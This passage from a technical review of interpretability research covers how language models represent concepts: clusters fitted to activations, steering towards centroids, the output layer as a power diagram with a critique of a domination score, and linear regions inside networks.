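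On the multiple-choice task, the single factor analyzer scored about 35% in both models, and the centroids alone scored 39% in Gemma. Shafran and colleagues take these low scores as evidence that complex tasks need local structure. But PCA, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, scored 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama, where it beat the MFA. The single factor analyzer may have failed because it had only 25 or 50 directions.

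### Steering towards a cluster

For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 centroids or SAE features per layer and had the language model continue the prompt "I think that" at 15 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated how fluent the text was and how well it matched a description of the centroid or feature. Each centroid or feature received a score that combined the two ratings at the steering strength that worked best for it.

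The centroids beat SAE features and difference-of-means vectors in most settings. They roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, with layer 8 as the exception. Larger MFAs were not consistently better. Simple prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction, still beat all the unsupervised methods. The centroids scored higher because the text they produced matched the target better, though it was somewhat less fluent than text from SAE features.

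However, the methods steered towards different targets. The target for each centroid was a description based on its own typical texts, while the target for each SAE feature was its published description. A broad theme such as film genres may be easier to write about than a specific SAE feature, so the difference in targets could explain part of the gap.

The cluster view also suggests that steering should change different activations in different ways. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) derives this from *optimal transport*, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest average squared distance. If both distributions are Gaussians with the same covariance, the solution is to add the difference of their means to every activation, as ordinary steering does. If the covariances differ, the solution also has to stretch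 or squeeze the distribution, so the change depends on the activation.

Suppose instead that the activations without a concept form two equally common clusters at 0 and 10, and those with the concept form two equally common clusters at 2 and 9. The means are 5 and 5.5, so ordinary steering adds 0.5 to every activation and brings neither cluster close to its target. Matching the clusters shifts the first by +2 and the second by −1. Abdullaev and colleagues blend such shifts smoothly, giving most weight to the clusters nearest the activation. Such clusters could explain some of the failures Braun found with single steering vectors.

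### What clusters imply for probes

The boundary between two clusters lies where they have equal responsibility. If all clusters have the same variance σ² in every direction, the responsible cluster is the one with the smallest

‖x − μₖ‖² − 2σ² log πₖ

This is the nearest-centre rule with an advantage for common clusters, and it has the same form as the rule for a power diagram. The ‖x‖² terms cancel, so the boundary is flat. On a line, the boundary between two clusters is at

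(μ₁ + μ₂)/2 + σ² log(π₁/π₂)/(μ₂ − μ₁)

For clusters centred at 0 and 4 with variance 1, the boundary is halfway, at 2, if they are equally common. If the cluster at 0 contains 90% of the activations, the boundary moves to 2 + log(9)/4 = 2.55. If that cluster were more than about 3,000 times as common as the other, the boundary would pass 4, and even an activation at the rare cluster's centre would be assigned to the common one.

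A linear probe can match these boundaries exactly. The same holds if all the clusters share a covariance of some other shape, though the boundary between two clusters is then not always perpendicular to the line between their centroids.

When the spreads differ, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary is curved. Take two equally common clusters on a line, both centred at 0, with variances 1 and 9. The narrow one has the higher density where

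x²/2 < x²/18 + log 3

which means |x| < 1.57. The territory of the wide cluster is in two pieces, one on each side, so it isn't convex and no single threshold can isolate it. The best threshold is right 62% of the time, while the rule with two boundaries is right 74% of the time.

The gap is much larger in high dimensions. If each of the same two clusters spreads equally in all 100 dimensions, activations in the narrow one have lengths of about 10 and those in the wide one have lengths of about 30. Length alone then separates them almost perfectly, but the best linear probe is right only 62% of the time, because every direction gives the same one-dimensional problem. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that an activation lacks the concept. If clusters differ in spread, a probe that can also use squares and products of the coordinates should do better on fresh examples.

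The clusters in an MFA have different loadings, so the boundaries between them are generally curved. The curvature matters little when the centroids are far apart relative to the clusters' spread, because a flat boundary then separates the clusters well enough. A concept that covers many clusters can be harder for a linear probe to detect. If 32,000 centroids in 4,096 dimensions are split into two groups at random, there is almost never a flat boundary that separates the groups. But the clusters of one concept are often neighbours, so they are easier to separate from the rest than a random group would be.

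### Several concepts in one activation

Responsibilities add up to one, and in high dimensions one cluster usually has nearly all of the total. This makes the sentence about a dog that is due at the vet on Wednesday as much of a problem for clusters as for points. If a "dog" cluster and a "Wednesday" cluster each had a responsibility of one half, it would mean that the activation came from one of the two and we can't tell which, not that both concepts are present.

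When an activation represents several concepts, the cluster can represent one and the local offset the others, as when offsets within the "National" cluster separate sport from politics. In the large MFAs, the offset has ten dimensions per cluster, and the fit treats any variation outside them as noise. Each combination of concepts can instead have its own cluster, but then the number of clusters multiplies, as it does with a separate centre for every combination of an animal and a day. Representing several concepts at once is less of a problem if different tokens carry different concepts, so that the activations for "dog" and "Wednesday" each fall in a suitable cluster. But the model still has to combine the information when a prediction depends on both.

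Clusters may also result from adding concepts together. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) treats each concept, such as tense or topic, as a variable with a few possible values. Its formula for activations resembles Liu and colleagues', but uses the log-probabilities of each variable's values instead of the log-probabilities of combinations of values. If the text makes both the tense and the topic clear, two tenses and three topics would produce six clusters, and an MFA would have to learn each centroid separately.

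We can test whether the concepts combine by addition by comparing the centroids. If they do, the step from a past-tense cluster to the matching present-tense cluster should be the same for every topic. If each combination of topic and tense has an unrelated position, the MFA describes something that a short list of directions would miss. Shafran and colleagues observe that adding a cluster's loadings often promotes the expected theme even when the activation starts outside the cluster, as we would expect if at least some of the local directions were global ones.

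The two accounts also differ on interference. In the cluster account, if mentioning Wednesday pushes an activation across a cluster boundary, the value measured along a local direction could change abruptly, because the next cluster has a different centroid and loadings. If concepts simply add up, mentioning Wednesday would not cause such a jump.

### Do the boundaries belong to the model or to the fit?

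The equations for an MFA's responsibilities define regions with exact boundaries, although Ma and Wolfinger object that a region in this approach is an empirically defined cluster without an exact geometric structure. The stronger objection is that the regions depend on choices that have nothing to do with the language model, so the model doesn't necessarily treat activations on the two sides of a boundary differently.

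In the example with clusters at 0 and 4, an activation at 2.3 belongs to the cluster at 4 if the two are equally common, but to the cluster at 0 if that one contains 90% of the data. A researcher could switch between these cases by choosing different texts, without changing how the language model processes the activation. The number of clusters also matters. "National" might have its own cluster in a large MFA and share a broader one in a small MFA.

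A Gaussian mixture can place a boundary where the data has no gap. On a line, two equally common Gaussian clusters with the same variance form a single hump if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. The fitted boundary then runs through the densest part of the data. With enough components, a mixture can also cover a smooth curve or sheet, so a good fit does not show that activations come in separate groups.

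The result also depends on the initial centroids. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways to choose them, and the average distance between the final centroids ranged from 72 to 144. They preferred to start from ordinary clustering because it gave better coverage of the data and a better fit. These distances measure how spread out the centroids are, not whether two runs find the same clusters. A direct test would match clusters between runs, as Peng and colleagues did with SAE directions.

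Some researchers who steer models with clusters don't treat the cluster boundaries as real. Abdullaev and colleagues use centroids as anchor points for nearby activations rather than as hidden classes. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) describes cluster boundaries as artificial and varies the steering continuously with how well a prompt matches a concept.

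An MFA also has to assign every activation to some cluster, including activations unlike any in its training data. A cluster's responsibility for such an activation can be close to one even though no cluster fits it. This can be detected from the total density p(x), which would be very low.

The steering results are better evidence for the centroids than for the boundaries, because they show that moving an activation towards a centroid often promotes that centroid's theme. To test a boundary, one could move an activation across it in small steps and measure the language model's output at each step. One could reasonably attribute the boundary to the language model if the output changed sharply there and the boundary stayed in the same place when the texts, the starting point and the number of clusters changed. A gradual change in output would suggest that the boundary is only a convenient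 way to divide the data.

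## The output layer as a power diagram

A language model's output layer gives token j the logit wⱼ · h + bⱼ, so the model's weights alone determine which token has the highest logit for each final activation h. The boundaries between tokens therefore don't depend on a researcher's choice of texts or number of clusters, whereas the boundary between two Gaussian clusters can move when either changes. Ma and Wolfinger define the concept "dog" as the set of final activations for which "dog" has the highest logit. A few lines of algebra show that these sets are the cells of a power diagram, but it is much less certain that the cells, or the numbers that describe them, show how a model organises concepts.

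### Centres with weights

In a Voronoi diagram, each point belongs to its nearest centre. In a power diagram, each centre cⱼ also has a weight νⱼ, and a point z belongs to the centre with the smallest value of

‖z − cⱼ‖² − νⱼ

Ma and Wolfinger call this value the Laguerre distance, although it can be negative. They take the definition from papers by Imai and colleagues (1985) and Aurenhammer (1987). If νⱼ is positive, we can picture a sphere with center cⱼ and radius √νⱼ. For a point outside the sphere, the Laguerre distance is the squared length of a tangent line from the point to the sphere.

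The walls are flat and the cells are convex, as in an ordinary Voronoi diagram, because the weights only shift the walls. If two centres are a distance D apart, the wall between them crosses the line from cⱼ to cₖ at a distance of

D/2 + (νⱼ − νₖ)/(2D)

from cⱼ. For centres 4 apart with equal weights, the wall is halfway, at 2. If νⱼ is larger by 8, the wall moves to 3. If it is larger by 20, the wall moves to 4.5, which is beyond cₖ, so that cₖ lies outside its own cell. Adding the same number to every weight changes nothing.

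*Reasoning About Categories in Conceptual Spaces* (2001) applied this construction to human categories. Gärdenfors and Williams replaced each prototype with a sphere and compared two ways of measuring the distance to it. Subtracting the radius from the ordinary distance gives walls that are generally curved, and categories that are star-shaped but not always convex. Using the tangent length gives flat walls and convex categories, which they named a "power categorization". In their account, the radius can reflect the size of the category, how much its examples vary, or how its qualities correlate. With equal radii, the result is an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

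This partly answers Hernández-Conde's objection that convexity requires all prototypes to count equally, since a prototype can gain influence in this way while every category stays convex.

### Why the highest logit has the smallest Laguerre distance

Ma and Wolfinger prove that the output layer forms a power diagram with

cⱼ = wⱼ/2 and νⱼ = bⱼ + ‖wⱼ‖²/4

The quickest way to check this is to multiply out the Laguerre distance:

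‖h − wⱼ/2‖² − bⱼ − ‖wⱼ‖²/4 = ‖h‖² − (wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every token, so the token with the highest logit has the smallest Laguerre distance. Their proof instead uses a correspondence between spheres and planes from Aurenhammer's paper. Each token's logit forms a sloping plane above activation space, and the token's cell is the region where its plane is highest. They credit Balestriero and colleagues (2019) with discovering this structure in neural networks. Their contribution is to use the cells to define concepts in a language model.

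The softmax probabilities also depend only on the Laguerre distances, because ‖h‖² cancels in the softmax too. They equal the responsibilities in a mixture of Gaussians that all have variance ½ in every direction, where heavier centres correspond to more common clusters.

The identity holds for any unembedding vectors and biases, including random ones, so no experiment could refute it. It is also not evidence that training has arranged concepts in any particular way.

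The centres and weights are also not unique. Centres at wⱼ with weights ‖wⱼ‖² + 2bⱼ give the same cells. More generally, we can rescale all the centres by the same positive factor and shift them all by the same vector without changing the cells, as long as we adjust the weights to match. The choice of centres and weights is therefore partly a matter of convention, even though the model's computation determines the cells.

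### Four tokens in two dimensions

A small example shows what the cells look like. Take a vocabulary of four tokens without biases:

| Token | Unembedding vector w | Centre c | Weight ν | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | between the directions (1, −2) and (1, 1) |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | between (1, 1) and (−2, 1) |
| C | (½, ½) | (¼, ¼) | 0.125 | empty |
| D | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | 2 | between (−2, 1) and (1, −2) |

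At h = (1, 0.5), the logits of A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0.75 and −3, and their Laguerre distances are −0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 4.25. Each distance is ‖h‖² minus the logit, where ‖h‖² = 1.25, so A has the highest logit and the smallest distance.

Without biases, doubling h doubles every logit and leaves their order unchanged. Each cell is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin. The direction of h alone determines which token is most probable, and its length affects only how confident the prediction is. For example, doubling h from (1, 0.5) to (2, 1) makes A 7.4 times as probable as B, up from 2.7 times.

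C never comes first, because its vector is a weighted average of the other three:

C = (5/12)A + (5/12)B + (1/6)D

Its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so C can at best tie with the others, at the origin.

If C has a bias of 1, its weight rises to 1.125 and it gains a cell, the triangle with corners (1, 1), (0.4, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.4). At (0.5, 0.5), C has a logit of 1.5, while A and B have 1. Because this cell is bounded, whether C has the highest logit now depends on the activation's length as well as its direction. At (1.5, 1.5), in the same direction, A and B have logits of 3 and C has 2.5. Many models rescale the final activation to a roughly fixed length just before the output layer. If that length were 2, no activation could fall inside the triangle, because its furthest corner is 1.41 from the origin.

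### Tokens that can never come first

Demeter and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the output layer has no biases, a token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others can never have the highest probability. They found signs of this in small language models, though the effect faded as they increased the number of dimensions to 200. Their detection method was approximate, and in a check against an exact algorithm, it detected 68% of the vectors that were inside the hull.

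*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) introduces an exact test that also handles biases. The paper starts from the possible orderings of the tokens by probability. Four tokens can be ordered in 24 ways, but only 12 of these orderings can occur in two dimensions without biases. In the example above, C does not come first in any of these 12.

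For a token to win, h must satisfy one linear inequality for each rival token. A linear programme can determine whether any h satisfies them all, but running one for every token in a vocabulary was too slow. Grivas and colleagues therefore first ran a quick search that starts at the token's own vector. If another token wins there, the search reflects the point across the wall between the two tokens and checks again. They ran the linear programme only on tokens for which this search failed.

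Of 143 translation models and seven language models tested, with 256 to 1,024 dimensions, 13 translation models had tokens that could never have the highest probability. These tokens were mostly rare or noisy. None of the language models had any. We would expect such tokens to be rare in so many dimensions, because a random vector almost never falls inside the convex hull of the others. A model could still produce one by sampling, since the token's probability is not zero.

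*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that having fewer dimensions than tokens restricts the log-probabilities a model can express, but that any token can still, in principle, be the most probable. For example, any number of vectors of equal length can lie on a circle in two dimensions, and each will have its own cell. The counts by Grivas and colleagues suggest that training nearly always finds an arrangement in which every token has a cell.

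### When the nearest vector wins

If there are no biases and all the unembedding vectors have the same length, all the weights are equal and the cells form an ordinary Voronoi diagram. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) describes tokens as Voronoi regions on a curved surface that contains the activations. Its derivation of the nearest-vector rule assumes equal lengths, no biases and a shared matrix for embedding and unembedding, but its formal definition of the regions omits the condition on length.

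The four-token example shows why the condition is necessary. C lies exactly at the activation (0.5, 0.5), so it is the nearest vector, but its logit is only 0.5, while A and B each have a logit of 1. Mabrok also defines the regions directly by which logit is highest, and that definition is correct whatever the vectors' lengths.

In *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023) use ordinary Voronoi cells to generate text. They spread each token's probability over the cell around its embedding, so that a sampling algorithm can move through continuous space. They don't claim that a model's output layer has the same boundaries.

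### Is the "dog" cell the concept of a dog?

Ma and Wolfinger define a category such as "pet" as the union of the cells for "dog", "cat", "bird" and so on. The "cat" cell can also belong to "mammal". Unlike any of the cluster methods, this definition gives each concept exact boundaries that come from the model.

The "dog" cell contains only the activations for which the model's most likely next word is "dog", not all the activations from texts about dogs. After "She took the dog to the", the most likely next word may be "vet" or "park", and the activation then lies in that word's cell, even though the prediction depends on information about the dog. Tokens also don't correspond exactly to concepts. Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that the token for "dog" can also be the beginning of "dogma", and a word that the tokenizer splits into several pieces has no cell.

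Another problem with unions of cells is that they depend only on which token is most probable. Suppose the model gives "very" a probability of 15% and ten animal names 8% each. The next token then has an 80% chance of being an animal name, but the activation is in the cell for "very" and so outside the union for "animal".

A union of cells need not be convex either. In the example, the category {A, B} covers about 217 degrees of the plane. The activation (1, −1.5) belongs to A and (−1.5, 1) belongs to B, but the point halfway between them, (−0.25, −0.25), belongs to D. No straight line can separate {A, B} from D, because a region on one side of a line through the origin covers at most 180 degrees. Yet the line x + y = 0 separates the vectors of A and B from the vector of D, so a line can separate the unembedding vectors of two categories even when no line separates their regions.

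Ma and Wolfinger give a criterion for separating the regions, which a linear programme can check. Two categories meet it if there is a direction v, a threshold α and a positive margin ε such that v · z is at most α − ε throughout one category and at least α + ε throughout the other. In a model without biases, no two categories with non-empty cells can meet it, because all the cones meet at the origin and points from both categories come arbitrarily close to each other there. Most current models are of this kind, and the criterion is useful for them only with a margin of zero, though {A, B} and D would fail it even then.

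### The separability experiment

Ma and Wolfinger used a linear probe instead of this criterion for real categories, assuming that a better definition of a concept should make two known categories easier to separate. They took words for animals, plants, events and cognition from WordNet and kept those that were a single token. For Phi-2, this left 93 animals, 48 plants, 1,302 events and 498 cognition words.

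They compared three representations of each word: the whitened unembedding vectors of Park and colleagues, the final activations that Xiong used, and their own representation from the power diagram. In each of 500 runs, they drew equal numbers of words from two categories, trained the probe on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average error rate and its standard deviation across runs.

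| Model | Categories | Whitened vectors | Final activations | Power diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Animal, plant | 0.121 ± 0.053 | 0.145 ± 0.060 | 0.111 ± 0.052 |
| Phi-2 | Event, cognition | 0.213 ± 0.022 | 0.192 ± 0.021 | 0.180 ± 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Animal, plant | 0.087 ± 0.020 | 0.148 ± 0.024 | 0.108 ± 0.024 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Event, cognition | 0.218 ± 0.021 | 0.226 ± 0.021 | 0.206 ± 0.022 |
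| Pythia-70M | Animal, plant | 0.167 ± 0.058 | 0.196 ± 0.067 | 0.179 ± 0.062 |
| Pythia-70M | Event, cognition | 0.241 ± 0.022 | 0.251 ± 0.024 | 0.193 ± 0.020 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Animal, plant | 0.101 ± 0.031 | 0.120 ± 0.035 | 0.128 ± 0.038 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Event, cognition | 0.237 ± 0.023 | 0.242 ± 0.025 | 0.198 ± 0.022 |

Mixing the two categories at random gave chance-level error rates in every comparison. The power diagram had the lowest error in five of the eight comparisons, including all four with events and cognition. For animals and plants, whitened vectors did better in every model except Phi-2.

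Most of the differences are small. In Phi-2, each run on animals and plants used 40 words of each kind and kept 32 of the 80 for testing, so the advantage of 0.010 over whitened vectors is about a third of a word per run. Averaging over 500 runs reduces the noise, but the runs reuse many of the same words, since each draws its 40 plants from the same 48. The clearest advantages are for events and cognition in the two smallest models, at 0.048 and 0.039 over the next best method, or about two standard deviations.

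It is also unclear what the probe received. The main text describes the representation of a cell as its "lifted point", ‖cⱼ‖² − νⱼ. Substituting the formulas for the centre and the weight gives

‖cⱼ‖² − νⱼ = −bⱼ

which is a single number, the token's bias with its sign reversed. Phi-2 has output biases, but the Gemma models and Pythia-70M do not, so in those three models the number is zero for every word. A probe that received only zeros would have an error rate of 0.5. The appendix states instead that the region representations follow the theorem, which suggests that the probe received the centres, perhaps together with the weights.

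If the classifier received only the centres, the comparison in these three models is between unembedding vectors before and after whitening. Whitening is an invertible linear map (apart from a shift of the origin), so if a flat boundary can separate two sets of words before whitening, one can still separate them afterwards. The error rates on new words can still differ, because many boundaries fit the training words and the one the classifier learns depends on the coordinates. Such a difference would reflect how well the classifier generalises from a few words, and would not show that regions define a concept better than vectors do.

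If the probe also received the weights, it had the squared length of each vector as an extra input. A flat boundary in these inputs can be a sphere in the original space, which might explain a lower error. One could test this by appending each vector's squared length to its whitened version.

### The domination score

Cells that do not overlap cannot represent the fact that every dog is an animal, at least not by containment. Ma and Wolfinger try to recover such relations from the centres and weights. They define the degree to which token j dominates token k as

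Domination(j → k) = νⱼ − νₖ − ‖cⱼ − cₖ‖²

The score equals the Laguerre distance of k minus that of j, both measured at cₖ, so it is the amount by which j's logit exceeds k's there. A positive score means that the wall between the two has moved past cₖ, as in the earlier example of two centres 4 apart whose weights differ by 20. Unlike a distance, the score changes when j and k are swapped.

Their theorem goes further and states that if the score is positive, the cell of j contains the cell of k. The example refutes this. Remove D and leave A, B and C without biases. A's domination over C is

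1 − 0.125 − 0.625 = 0.25

At (−1, −1), however, C has a logit of −1 while A and B each have −2, so C has the highest logit. C's cell is therefore non-empty, and none of its points belong to A.

The proof fails at its last step. It shows that cₖ is closer to j than to k in Laguerre distance, even though the distance to k is smallest there, and concludes that every other point must also be closer to j. But the distance to j can grow faster than the distance to k as we move away from cₖ. The distance to k minus the distance to j is a linear function of position, so it is negative on the far side of the wall between j and k. Since the cells of a power diagram do not overlap, the stated containment could hold only if k's cell were empty, as C's is when D is present. The intended claim seems to be the weaker one that Ma and Wolfinger give as motivation, that the centre of the narrower concept lies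 in the region of the broader one.

Containment of the spheres is no better an interpretation. Without output biases, the sphere around each wⱼ/2 has radius ‖wⱼ‖/2, so all the spheres pass through the origin. Two spheres can therefore never be completely separate, and one can contain the other only if their vectors point in the same direction. This rules out most of the ways of meeting that Ma and Wolfinger use to motivate their approach.

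What the score measures in such a model is fairly simple. It reduces to

½(wⱼ · wₖ − ‖wₖ‖²)

This can be positive only if j has the longer vector, so "animal" can dominate "dog" only if the vector for "animal" is longer. But in the theory of Park and colleagues, narrower concepts have longer vectors. This is not a direct contradiction, because Park and colleagues estimate a vector for the whole category after whitening, while the domination score uses the raw vector of the word "animal".

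### A score that depends on a convention

Adding one vector t to every unembedding vector raises all the logits by the same amount, t · h, so the probabilities don't change. Xiong mentions this invariance in his description of the softmax. The domination score, however, changes by

½(wⱼ − wₖ) · t

With t = (−1, 0), A becomes (1, 0), C becomes (−½, ½), and A's score over C falls from 0.25 to −0.5. Which concept scores as broader can therefore differ between two models that give identical predictions. Many of the coordinate changes that Yao and colleagues describe can have the same effect, because they alter the distances between centres.

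One could defend the score by arguing that training favours one version. Weight decay, for instance, penalises long vectors and so favours the version whose vectors average to zero. That would be a reason to subtract the average before calculating the scores, and to check that the hierarchy results still hold.

### The hierarchy experiment

In the first test, a case study of the token "Dogs" in Phi-2, the full score placed "puppy", "furry" and "barking" below "Dogs" and "Pets", "mammalian" and "Animals" above it. The distance between centres is symmetric, so it could not tell the two groups apart. "Furry" and "barking" are not kinds of dog, so the score seems to reflect association as well as hierarchy.

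For the larger test, Ma and Wolfinger counted every word in a WordNet category as falling under the category's name. They adjusted the score by subtracting the category name's average domination over a random set of background tokens, and counted a relation as found if the result was positive. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the random baseline in brackets.

| Model | Animal | Plant | Event | Cognition |
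|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 73.3 (50.6) | 88.4 (51.6) | 72.4 (51.6) | 58.7 (51.1) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.7 (57.9) | 61.2 (57.7) | 74.8 (57.0) | 65.0 (57.8) |
| Pythia-70M | 92.5 (54.0) | 90.2 (53.8) | 55.8 (54.4) | 45.2 (53.8) |
| Gemma-3-270M | 96.1 (48.0) | 95.1 (45.9) | 98.2 (47.0) | 95.4 (45.9) |

Fourteen of the 16 results are above their random baselines, some by a wide margin. The two below their baselines are animals in Gemma-2-2B and cognition in Pythia-70M. The accuracies are given without standard deviations, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real.

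Ma and Wolfinger also report that their score consistently beats the lattice method, which scored between 34% and 57%. Their score was lower in one case, cognition in Pythia-70M, where the lattice method scored 49.9%. The lattice method relies on directions for attributes such as "can fly", but Ma and Wolfinger used principal components of the word vectors instead, so the comparison is not a fair test of it. They describe the attribute tables as unavailable, although Xiong states that his datasets and code are openly available. With real attributes, the lattice method did clearly better than Xiong's own random baselines.

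The adjustment for background tokens changes what the test measures. The weight of the category name appears in both terms and cancels. In a model without biases, a word then counts as falling under "animal" if

w(animal) · w(word) − ‖w(word)‖²

is larger than its average over the background tokens. A word can pass because it is related to "animal", or just because its vector is short. The background tokens come from the whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments and pieces of code, while the words being tested are all complete English words. If complete words tend to have shorter vectors, nearly all of them will pass whatever the category.

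This might explain why Gemma-3-270M scored over 95% in all four categories while the much larger Gemma-2-2B scored between 57% and 75%. We would not expect a smaller model to know more about which things are animals. A simple control would test whether "animal" also dominates "rose" and "pine". If it dominates them about as often as it dominates "dog" and "cat", the score does not measure hierarchy. A second control would count how often "dog" dominates "animal".

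### Consequences for probes, clusters and interference

The wall between two tokens is perpendicular to the difference between their unembedding vectors. For example, the wall between "king" and "queen" is perpendicular to w(queen) − w(king), the offset that Park and colleagues use to define the gender direction. If all gender pairs have parallel offsets, the walls separating the two words in each pair are also parallel. At the output layer, then, the same weights can be described in terms of either regions or directions.

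As with ordinary Voronoi cells, one flat boundary can separate any two cells, but it can't always separate one cell from all the others. When categories are unions of cells, one flat boundary may not separate even two of them, as with {A, B} and D.

Like any Voronoi diagram, the power diagram doesn't imply that the activations form clusters. Mabrok estimated that in six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the activations vary in only 1% to 3% as many dimensions as the space has, so they probably never occupy most of each cell's volume. If the activations lie on a curved surface, the part of a convex cell that they occupy may not be convex, or even connected.

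He also measured an "expressibility gap", the share of the activations' surface on which no token has a clear lead. This share grew almost in proportion to the threshold for a clear lead. If activations lay far from the walls, the share would have stayed near zero until the threshold was large. The result suggests that activations extend right up to the walls, with no empty space between one token's activations and the next.

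Interference has an exact meaning here. If "dog" leads "cat" by some number of logits, the distance from the activation to the wall between them is

(logit(dog) − logit(cat)) / ‖w(dog) − w(cat)‖

As with nearest centres, mentioning Wednesday puts "cat" ahead only if it moves the activation across the wall. A smaller movement towards the wall still changes the probabilities, so the top token can stay the same while becoming much less probable. In the example, moving the activation from (1, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.7) leaves A in first place, but its odds over B fall from 2.7 to 1.2.

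## Regions inside the network

The cells of the output layer divide only the final activations. In earlier layers, the network's nonlinear units divide activation space into much smaller pieces, and several researchers have proposed that concepts are groups of these pieces.

### Two units and four regions

A ReLU unit computes ReLU(w · x + b), which is zero on one side of a flat boundary and w · x + b on the other. On each side, the unit is *affine*, meaning linear plus a constant. The boundaries of all the units in a layer divide its input space into *linear regions*. Within each region, no unit switches on or off, so the layer is affine.

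Take two units that read a two-dimensional input (x, y):

unit 1 = ReLU(2x − 2)

unit 2 = ReLU(x + y − 1)

Unit 1 is on to the right of the line x = 1, and unit 2 is on above the line x + y = 1. The lines cross at (1, 0) and cut the plane into four regions:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Layer output | Centre | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| on | off | (2x − 2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
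| off | on | (0, x + y − 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| on | on | (2x − 2, x + y − 1) | (3, 1) | 4 |

The last two columns describe a power diagram. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues proved in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) that the linear regions of any such layer are the cells of a power diagram. A region's centre c is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, and the region's weight is ‖c‖² + 2β, where β is the sum of those units' biases. For example, both units are on at (2, 1), and the four Laguerre distances, in table order, are 5, 1, 1 and −3.

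The algebra resembles that of the output layer. The Laguerre distance from x to a region's centre is

‖x − c‖² − (‖c‖² + 2β) = ‖x‖² − 2(c · x + β)

and c · x + β is the sum of w · x + b over the units that are on in that region. This sum is largest when it includes exactly the units for which w · x + b is positive, and those are the units that are on at x. The region that contains x therefore has the smallest distance. As with the output layer, the result holds for random weights too, so it is not evidence about concepts.

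A region does not have to contain its own centre. For example, the region where only unit 1 is on has its centre at (2, 0), but both units are on at that point.

### Far more regions than concepts

The next layer divides each region again. Its boundaries are straight within a region and bend where they cross into another, because the first layer computes a different function there. The new boundaries form a separate power diagram inside each region, so a deep network produces nested power diagrams. The resulting pieces are still convex.

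The number of regions grows very quickly with the number of units. In two dimensions, 12 units can create at most 79 regions, even though they have 4,096 possible on-off combinations. This limit hardly matters in high dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 10,000 boundaries in general position create more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ regions.

Balestriero and colleagues counted how many images shared a region in image classifiers of ordinary size. No region contained more than one image at any point in training. Images shared regions only in much smaller networks, and only when the count was limited to the first few layers. A region that contains a single picture of a dog cannot represent "dog", so anyone who treats concepts as regions has to explain how the regions form groups.

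### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed that a feature is a group of nearby linear regions that apply similar functions. They call the regions polytopes, but these are different from Park and colleagues' category polytopes, which have concepts as their corners. Black and Sharkey's team labels each region with a *spline code*, a list of ones and zeros that records which units are on. Two regions that share a wall differ in only one unit, so they usually apply similar functions.

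This proposal modifies the direction view, because a direction can still have a meaning within a group of regions but may have a different one elsewhere. Black and colleagues made it partly in response to an experiment in which they scaled up a hidden activation for a picture of a cougar. With enough scaling, the network classified the picture as a cheetah, although the activation's direction had not changed.

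They tested three predictions on the image classifier InceptionV1, and one of them also on GPT-2:

- Groups of regions should each have one meaning. When they clustered the spline codes from GPT-2 Small, they found coherent groups, such as one for "http" and "https". But the directions they extracted from one of its layers also mostly had a single meaning, so this result does not favour regions over directions.
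- Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, after correcting for the distance between the activations. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.
- When they scaled an activation, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. They found a dense shell of boundaries between the activation and the origin. But when they scaled activations up, the class often changed where there were few boundaries.

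Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It replaces directions that are valid everywhere with directions that are valid only locally, and they had no way to break a network down into features that people could understand one at a time.

### Grouping regions by units or by function

A spline code specifies the state of every unit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the resulting region can be too small. They instead specify only a few units, which are latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than the language model's own units. In their account, a concept can correspond to the region where several chosen latents are all active, regardless of the other latents' states. With ReLU latents, this region is convex.

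They prove that a finite set of latents can separate a concept from everything else in the data if and only if the convex hull of the concept's examples contains no other data points (and none come arbitrarily close to it). For a finite list of examples in thousands of dimensions, this is a weak requirement that even a nonsense category would usually meet, as with the category polytopes. The theorem also allows any choice of latents, so it doesn't show that training finds the ones needed.

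*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) compares regions by what the network does in them. The centre of a region equals the sum of the gradients of all the outputs with respect to the input. Researchers can also compute this sum for networks with smooth activation functions. The hypothesis is that features are directions among these centres rather than among activations. Two inputs then count as similar if the network responds in similar ways to small changes in them.

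Probing the centres addresses the problem that a probe can find information the model never uses. Walker and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures of artificially coloured clothing and varied how well the colour predicted the type of clothing. They report that probes on the centres were less likely than probes on activations to detect colour as a spurious feature.

However, adding up the gradients discards information. If two regions apply the same function except that two outputs are swapped, their centres are identical. The sum also depends on the coordinates of the output, so rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match can change the centres for a layer that writes to it without changing the model's predictions.

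### Stable regions with sharp edges

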